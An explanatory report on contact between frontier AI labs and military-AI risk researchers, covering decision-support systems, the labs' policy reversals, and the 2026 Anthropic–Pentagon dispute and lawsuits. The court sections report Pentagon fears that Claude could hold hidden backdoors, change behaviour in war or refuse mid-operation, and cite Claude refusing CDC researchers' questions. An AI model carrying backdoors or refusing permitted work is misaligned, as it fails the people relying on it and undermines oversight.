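# The separation between frontier AI labs and researchers on military decision-support and autonomous-weapons risks

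## Who are the groups, and what would it mean for them to be separate?

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets, plan attacks and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Some of this AI now comes from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Their main products are foundation models, large models that they train on broad data and that customers adapt to many uses, including military ones. Most people who study how AI goes wrong in war work elsewhere, in arms-control institutes, humanitarian organisations, university departments of security studies, defence test offices and safety engineering.

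Some of those outsiders say that the two groups have little contact. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes AI researchers as largely isolated from discussions about governing military AI. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group and persistent critic of the AI industry, was harsher in June 2024, writing that the AI safety debate was silent on war, arguably the highest-stakes risk of all. Neither source gave counts to support its claim. The 2025 work is a position paper about AI researchers in general, most of whom have never worked at a frontier lab, and AI Now was arguing for a moratorium. Their claims are hypotheses, and testing them requires first defining the groups and what it would mean for them to be separate.

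### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information or actions for a commander, who formally makes the decision. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. The definition in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Sari (2026) quotes, is similar and does not mention AI. Sari's early example is the Phalanx, a shipboard gun in service since 1980 that handles everything from search to kill assessment without operator input. Some classifications even include landmines.

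The two kinds of system also work at different points in an attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision support is already used in the last three. They think its use in setting goals is still more aspiration than practice. Wolf, in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, draws the usual distinction that decision support by definition keeps a human in the loop.

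Suppose an officer has two minutes to decide on twelve possible targets. A model has analyzed drone footage, phone records and intercepted messages, and ranked the targets by the likelihood that each is a combatant. She may approve or reject any of them. This is decision support by every definition above. She has only ten seconds per target, though, which is enough to read a name, a score and a map reference but not to open the footage behind them. If she has no other source of information, her approval adds almost nothing to the model's ranking.

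Blanchard and Bruun attribute this to two causes that reinforce each other. Speed lets attacks follow one another before better information arrives, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own critical judgement, makes people less inclined to wait for that information. At worst, the operator passively approves what the system recommends, and the military is in effect using decision support as an autonomous weapon.

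This can happen without any change to the software. If the same officer has two hours, an analyst who checks the footage and the authority to send the list back, she is deciding again. If the list is connected to a fire-control system that points the weapon while she reads, as in some experimental programmes, she moves further from making the decision. The American Patriot missile system allows both arrangements. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has selected, and in auto-fire mode, the system engages it on its own.

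The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems still matters. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does no harm until a person believes it and acts on it. The two also differ legally. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, which plainly includes autonomous weapons but may or may not include decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), according to Blanchard and Bruun, holds that the obligation covers such software when it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how people use weapons. States have not settled the question. So whether anyone must review the officer's ranking model before she uses it can depend on whether it is labelled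 decision support or an autonomous weapon.

Her case is just as hard to classify under the working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons that a UN group of government experts agreed on in September 2026. According to an unofficial machine transcript from the United Nations, the chair told delegates that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He added that a weapon falls within the definition if it picks its own targets from a class, and he contrasted this with a specific group that personnel have determined themselves, such as one particular formation. On that reading, a missile sent at an entry on the officer's list would seem to fall outside, because a human chose the target, even though the choice took only ten seconds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use a far broader definition that includes any system in which machine learning contributes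 to advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "AI" itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues for cutting the word from the debate as far as possible, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Its examples support this. Intelligence processing is the furthest removed from the use of force. A tool that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted Russian radio traffic, for instance, might misread a harmless local idiom as a threat, but it leaves the decision to strike with people. Lavender, an Israeli target-nomination system, scores individuals on features such as their phone contacts, social media links and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. (Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence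 analysts.) The worry with target nomination is that people hand over a judgement that the law expects them to make themselves.

Weapons raise different concerns. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. A person has already picked the target or set tight limits, so the remaining concern is mostly reliability. Wood and colleagues distinguish this from autonomy over a full mission, where a system plans its own attack from a broad goal. The German firm Helsing has tested software that flew a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise. If such aircraft fly as wingmen, the human commander may have too many machines to direct and may come to look like the bottleneck. Swarms add the problem that nobody can confidently predict how an armed drone will behave once it loses contact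 with the others.

The published examples of language models are at the advisory end of this range. Vendors offer them for drafting reports and briefing commanders, and Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition for a given target. The officer with the list is therefore a better example than the drone of how a frontier lab's product would contribute to the use of force.

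### Who studies what

Safety teams in frontier labs test whether people can use prompts to get around a model's restrictions and whether the model would give real help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also study alignment, the degree to which a model pursues the objectives its developers or operators intend. They publish research papers, safety frameworks and system cards, which report test results when a model is released. They value evaluations that they can run again on the next model. If such a team examined the officer's ranking tool, it would want to know whether the model follows her instructions and reports its uncertainty honestly. Even if the model did both, the strike could still be unlawful, because the law concerns what happens to the people on the list rather than whether the model did what the operator intended.

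Specialists in arms control and international humanitarian law study that second question. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. The best known of these specialists is the ICRC, which argued in a submission to the UN that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that no machine can do so for them. It also accepted that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm. UNIDIR, the UN's own institute for disarmament research, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where Blanchard and Bruun work, publish policy reports. Blanchard and Bruun's report draws on earlier SIPRI research, published literature and consultations with selected experts; they tested no model. Stop Killer Robots is a campaign, and much of its output resembles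 its *Box V* (2026), a statement to delegates about the wording of a draft. This group uses legal reasoning, the positions that states take and reports from battlefields as evidence. Its main audience is diplomats, who agreed in November 2026 to two more years of work without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Security scholars study how people make decisions under pressure. They run wargames in which officers, officials or students respond to an invented crisis. In experimental wargames, they change one thing between groups, such as whether the players have an AI adviser, and use the difference in behaviour as evidence. They would ask whether officers with the ranked list approve more strikes than officers without it. They publish their findings in international relations journals or through think tanks. Some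 work inside the armed forces, including Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College, who co-wrote the position paper on AI researchers' isolation.

Defence testers are closer still to the military. Test and evaluation is how a defence ministry checks that a system works safely and as required, before and after it goes into the field. Testers rely on trials of the whole system in conditions like those of its actual use. They check, for example, whether the ranking holds up when a sensor fails or the operator has not slept. Much of what they find stays inside government. Testers also have difficulties with AI. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, certification procedures were developed for conventional systems and offer little clarity on AI-specific measures, and militaries around the world have said that they lack the expertise to update their doctrine.

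Safety engineers come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where nobody may switch on a system until someone has made a case for it. AI Now applies their method in its criticism of military AI. The engineer starts with a claim about a defined use, agrees a threshold for how often and how badly the system may fail, and then looks for evidence that the system stays within it. The system is "fit for use" only once the engineer has that evidence. AI Now adds that nobody can evaluate these systems in the abstract. This is its sharpest disagreement with the labs, because a foundation model has no single intended use. A safety engineer would learn very little about the officer's list from a high score on a general test. A lab could reply that it cannot foresee every use of a general product and that the customer should test the finished system, but that is fair only if the customer can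 see enough of the model to do so.

### Five channels, and one distinction

Because "separate" could mean many things, a general claim that the groups are separate is hard to prove or refute. The claim is easier to test by looking for five kinds of link between them, each of which can be checked independently: joint authorship, movement of staff, funding, access to models and deployment data, and shared risk categories.

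Joint authorship is the easiest measure to check, since papers list their authors' employers. The Simmons-Edler paper lists author addresses at Harvard and the Army War College, so it connects AI research with security scholarship, but none of its authors gives a frontier lab as an employer. This measure misses unsigned advice and reports barred from publication, so a low count of joint papers will overstate the separation somewhat.

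Career histories show whether people move between the two groups, provided one looks at the work they did before and after each move. A humanitarian lawyer who joins a lab's safety team counts as moving between them, but a former officer who joins a lab to sell to the government does not, because the military is not one of the two groups.

Funding is harder to interpret. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for Blanchard and Bruun's report. An institute might turn down a lab's money to protect its independence, so a lack of lab funding would not necessarily mean that the lab was uninterested.

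Many outsiders can query a lab's public model, but far fewer can examine the version that a military runs on a classified network, a government network for secret information restricted to people with security clearance. Even fewer can see the records of what that version recommended and what officers then did. AI Now describes a double barrier, in which corporate secrecy shields the developer and military classification shields how the model is used.

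The last channel is shared risk categories, meaning whether the groups name the same dangers in the documents they work from. Vocabulary gives a first indication, but an unreliable one, because an idea can remain in a text after some of the words for it are removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the September text, all terms that any machine-learning engineer would recognise. Yet the chair, in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, said that the agreed measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. He also thanked UN bodies, the ICRC, civil society and academia for their contributions,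 but no AI company. This fits the claim of separation but is weak evidence for it, since AI companies could have attended without being thanked.

All five channels concern ties between labs and independent researchers on military risk. Ties between labs and militaries are a separate matter and need separate evidence. A lab can hold defence contracts, employ retired officers and place engineers with clearances on a classified network without ever speaking to a lawyer at the ICRC or a scholar who runs wargames. Another lab could pay for research on humanitarian law while forbidding weapons work in its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. A defence contract therefore doesn't prove that a lab understands the dangers of military use, or that it shuts out the people who study them.

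Defence testers don't fit neatly into this distinction. They know military risk as well as anyone, so a lab that works with a government test office every week has real contact with that knowledge. But the testers answer to the customer, they often cannot publish, and outsiders cannot check what they found or whether the lab acted on it. Contact with them is therefore evidence against separation, but weaker evidence than contact with a researcher who is free to publish unwelcome results.

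## How did the labs leave military work and return to it?

In about ten years, leading AI developers went from calling for a ban on autonomous weapons to selling models to the Pentagon. Several stayed out of military work altogether for part of that time, then dropped their bans on it one after another from 2024. In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the terms. Military-AI risk researchers played a real part in the early opposition, but their role in the later decisions is much harder to find.

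### Opposition and withdrawal, 2015 to 2023

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed, including Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of DeepMind. So did Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI later that year and started xAI in 2023.

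The signatories mainly argued that autonomous weapons would be cheap because they need no rare materials. They expected that once one major power built them, others would follow, and the weapons would eventually reach the black market. They compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

Arms-control specialists had influenced the letter. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British disarmament group that had brought it into the international debate two years earlier. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the letter's organisers, had briefed government delegates in Geneva that April. The letter was also easy to sign, because no AI lab had a military business to lose and the proposed ban excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. It didn't cover decision support either, so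 software that ranked targets for an officer would still have been allowed.

The institute went further in July 2018 with a pledge, though nobody could enforce it. Signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone who did. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its three founders signed as individuals.

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. The involvement of Google, DeepMind's owner, became public in March 2018. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, organised a letter supporting the employees, which more than a thousand academics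 signed. They argued that software that labels objects for an analyst is only a short step from software that picks targets.

Maven was decision support, so the protest extended the opposition well beyond the weapons that the 2015 letter had covered. The protest led Google to tell its staff in early June that it would not renew the contract. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but it kept the option of other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The scholars' letter helped, but the employees probably mattered more, because they had protested first and Google needed them. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

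Other developers wrote their own bans. OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses, and Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models included a similar ban. A company that refuses all military customers does not need to work out how a logistics query differs from a target list, or which of the two would worry a humanitarian lawyer. The bans therefore kept the labs out of military work but also, perhaps unintentionally, removed their most obvious reason to consult people who study it.

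### The return, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI moved first, rewriting its policy on 10 January 2024 to drop the words "military and warfare". *The Intercept* reported the change two days later. OpenAI kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people. It said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Outside critics, including AI Now, commented after the change. That December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defences against drones.

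Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version. Meta argued that American open models should serve American security. Its ban on military use had also been nearly impossible to enforce, since anyone can download Llama and run it without Meta's knowledge.

Anthropic had begun earlier in the year, making exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies in June 2024. In November it joined with Amazon and the defence software company Palantir to offer its Claude models to intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic described itself as the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing on the later dispute.

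Google reversed its position on 4 February 2025, when it deleted the section of its AI principles that had ruled out weapons. Hassabis, who had signed both the letter and the pledge, co-wrote the announcement. He and his co-author argued that AI had become a global competition, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Human Rights Watch criticised the decision two days later.

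In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By then, seven years after Maven, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had dropped or loosened their restrictions on military work.

The companies cited national security and competition, mostly with China, as the reasons for these changes. They did not attribute any of the changes to advice from arms-control specialists, humanitarian lawyers or scholars who run wargames. They may have consulted such experts privately, but public accounts of the return to military work mention researchers on military risk only as critics of decisions the companies had already made.

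The government did examine the labs closely before it relied on them, but it was checking whether they could be trusted with secrets and whether their systems were secure. The best public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's later lawsuits. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and other officials approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified workloads. An expert in proportionality or automation bias would have had little to do in these reviews.

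From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

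In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon (which now also calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to military staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two prohibitions.

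On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made this bargaining position general policy. In the department's new AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appears under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" in responsible AI.

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI had accepted the clause by then or did so soon afterwards, and that they also removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI accepted it for GenAI.mil on 9 February. It offered the military the same ChatGPT that the public uses, with the usual safeguards, so the model could still refuse some requests. Albergotti's sources said that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deal. As with Maven, the company was worried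 about how its own engineers would react. Some staff favoured the deal because they did not want to leave military work to xAI's Grok.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. According to the court's summary of the emails, Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by writing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that a model might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On the limit on autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also offered several times to help move Claude out of the Pentagon's systems if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

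On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said other vendors had never raised them. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that would let the government treat Claude as essential and compel Anthropic to provide it without restrictions.

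Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours, OpenAI announced that it would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social-credit system. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits, but the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and punished Anthropic.

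Anthropic and OpenAI differed in how they tried to enforce their limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold whatever the law allowed. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the standard, referred to existing law and Pentagon policy, and added its own protections. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. It argued that this approach gave better protection than a usage policy alone.

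OpenAI had a point, because a usage policy is a promise by the customer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own policy and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. But technical safeguards are also limited, because the coordinates and sensor readings a model receives usually don't indicate whether a person will check its answer or a launcher will act on it. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which *The Information* later published.

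Critics, many of them OpenAI's own users and employees, thought the surveillance terms were weak. On 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced stronger language on the surveillance of Americans and admitted that the company had rushed the deal. He also said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and he asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. The announcement included plans for a working group of labs, cloud companies and defence officials. OpenAI had revised its published limit on surveillance within days, under pressure from the public and its staff. Its limit on autonomous weapons, where arms-control specialists have the most to say, attracted less attention.

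### From the designation to the May agreements

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His officials relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model could contain hidden backdoors. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

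They did not reach an agreement. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had arranged to use AI models and services from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems. Meanwhile, the government was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The National Security Agency had begun to deploy it in April.

The emails between Amodei and Michael became public around the start of July, in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded from them that the two sides had been fighting over who decides how the American military uses frontier AI, more than over access to Claude. That fits the emails, since the Pentagon already had Claude and Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

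The ban took effect gradually. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael said that by September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

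### The Pentagon's case and the companies'

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for how the country fights, and a software vendor is not. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank sympathetic to the administration, made this argument more calmly than Hegseth or Trump did. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but denied that it may become embedded in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

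There is also a practical worry that a limit could delay the military in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that, at the meeting of 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, the suggestion was alarming, because a shipboard gun like the Phalanx works in seconds and a crew under attack has no time to call a company in San Francisco. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but a general who heard about the suggestion could reasonably worry about having to make such a call.

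Michael gave a third reason in the CNBC interview of 20 November that Freedom Bunker reports. He said that the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, so a model they cannot use for weapons development or battlefield management is useless to much of the supply chain. His description of Anthropic's rules is broader than the two prohibitions still in dispute by the winter, and he may have had the earlier policy in mind.

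The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also wrote on 26 February that it had no interest in either of the things Anthropic was trying to prevent: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. An obvious reply is that this promise should then have been easy to put in a contract. The department could answer that doing so would concede the principle, and that a vague prohibition in a vendor's contract causes trouble in borderline cases even when nobody wants to do what it forbids.

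Anthropic didn't claim authority over military decisions. Amodei's public statement acknowledged that the department makes them and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. In his email of 15 January, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not a judgement on how the department ran its operations. A manufacturer is well placed to make such a claim, just as an engine maker can say that an engine isn't certified for a certain altitude without claiming authority over the air force.

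The comparison works better for the limit on weapons than for the one on surveillance. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect too much, but mainly because the company considers mass surveillance of Americans a violation of rights even if the model works perfectly. The Pentagon was right to see this as a political judgement. Plenty of companies make such judgements about their customers, but the question is whether a supplier can keep making them once the customer depends on it.

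The word "lawful" also doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons are allowed. American policy on them, Directive 3000.09, requires senior review for certain systems and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't prohibit such weapons. International law contains no specific ban either. So "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the law, and specialists still dispute how the law applies to autonomous weapons. It is also unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers the Phalanx, which fires at missiles but could kill the pilot of an aircraft. Amodei and Michael were trying to draft by email, over a winter, the kind of definition that diplomats and lawyers have spent years on.

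### Two lawsuits under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. The cases have similar names and ended in opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
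| First ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no stay for Anthropic |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest known step | Government's appeal against the March injunction, on hold since April and still open in October | Anthropic's request for a full-court rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November |

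In California, Judge Rita Lin had to apply a statute that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Congress passed it in 2010 to address attacks on military computers. She found no basis for treating Anthropic as a saboteur. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon has it, and the government dropped its claim of backdoor access during the case. That left only the Pentagon's distrust of a company that criticised it in public. Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it due process.

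The judge was equally unimpressed by the government's conduct over the designation. A few days before Hegseth called Claude a threat to national security, he had warned that he would treat it as essential to national security, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. Her order struck down the designation under section 3252, the ban across the federal government and the order that contractors avoid Anthropic entirely, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

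Before that ruling, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold to wait for the Washington court.

The judges in Washington applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and were more deferential to the government from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

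Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation on 25 September. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, they read the 2018 law as requiring only that Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. On their reading, a supplier could be a risk without any hostile intent. They didn't dispute Lin's view that the older law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that an over-restricted model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also requires malice.

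The two courts also read some of the facts differently. Claude had once refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Washington majority counted this as evidence that Claude might fail the military. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the commercial model, that Anthropic had helped fix the problem, and that nobody at the agency had suspected malice. The majority also relied on a report that Anthropic had considered a potential military operation a breach of its terms. According to Lin, an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei had then confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object.

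Lin's reading of these incidents seems better supported by the details, but the incidents don't settle the wider question. A model trained to refuse some requests might refuse the wrong one in a war. Katsas and Rao stressed this risk at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's concern that the model is "still unpredictable" and Rao's description of it as a "fundamental black box". Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Both sides thus thought that Claude could fail badly in combat, but they disagreed about what followed. Anthropic concluded that the military should not use Claude for certain jobs, while the Pentagon concluded that it could not let Anthropic decide which jobs to rule out.

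As a result, Anthropic is still shut out of Pentagon supply chains. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement, because Lin's order doesn't affect it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, since it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Those reversals are a small sample. Also on 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely"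 a supply-chain risk.

### Who negotiated, and what they knew

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, negotiated the most closely watched limits on military AI so far. Amodei trained as a physicist and has spent his career in AI research. Michael came to the Pentagon from business, where he was best known as an Uber executive. Lin also places Hegseth and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, at the February meeting. She identifies no one in the talks as a specialist in the law of armed conflict, a scholar of military decision-making or a weapons tester. Both organisations employ lawyers, and the Pentagon employs many experts on the subject. Some of them may have advised in the background, but the published arguments show little sign of it.

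When Anthropic sued in California, it supported its request for an injunction with declarations from five of its own executives: its chief science officer, its head of policy, and the heads of its public-sector business, sales and finance. They could explain how Claude behaves and what the ban would cost. But whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon also depends on the sensor, the target, the time available, what a person can still stop, and how many wrongful deaths count as too many. Anthropic was probably right that Claude wasn't ready, since nobody had built it for such work, but it based that view on its own training and testing, without seeing how the military used the model.

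The Pentagon had people who could have tested the claim. Whenever the department receives a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations before approving the model for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic only answers questions and responds to feedback. These evaluations are directly relevant to the danger Michael described, that a model might have hidden biases or change its behaviour. Yet the Pentagon made little visible use of its own testers, just as Anthropic made little visible use of outsiders. In the record, as Judge Lin describes it, the department doesn't discuss the evaluations or explain why they would fail to find such faults.

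Outside experts eventually contributed through briefs to the judges. The docket of the Washington case lists fifteen briefs for Anthropic in the main round and one, from AFPI's Thayer, for the government. Those supporting Anthropic included civil-liberties groups, trade associations, former judges, investors, a law professor, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. None of the briefs came from the ICRC, SIPRI or Stop Killer Robots, though an American court may not be a natural place for them to intervene. Three of the fifteen came from people with military or security experience. Former service secretaries wrote one, former national-security officials wrote another, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, wrote the third with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that has studied AI in nuclear command.

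That last brief is the clearest case of an outside research group with knowledge of military AI taking part in the dispute. The court received it on 22 April, seven weeks after the designation. By then the judges were deciding whether Hegseth had acted within the law, and a ruling on that could not establish how reliable Claude would be in a weapon.

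## How separate are the communities today?

There seems to be no published count of contacts between frontier labs and military-AI risk researchers. The closest quantitative evidence concerns a different divide, between AI safety researchers, who work on problems such as alignment and loss of control, and AI ethics researchers, who work on problems such as bias and surveillance. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in those two fields and found that most researchers write papers with others in their own field. The study applies to military AI only by analogy, but it is still worth examining because anyone who tried to measure the military case would run into the same problems.

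### What the nearest study measured

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper with only safety keywords as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified authors the same way, by combining their papers' scores. Their author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

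Homophily, their main measure, is the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same field. To measure bridge concentration, they found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and calculated how many pass through the few best-connected authors. They also measured the length of these chains. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors and repeated the measurements.

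| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship links within one field | 83.1% | not reported |
| Chains through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results count authors, not papers. The top 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the co-authorship chains between the fields with the real field labels, and on 86.4% with random labels. Nearly all of that concentration is therefore a normal feature of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people link everyone else.

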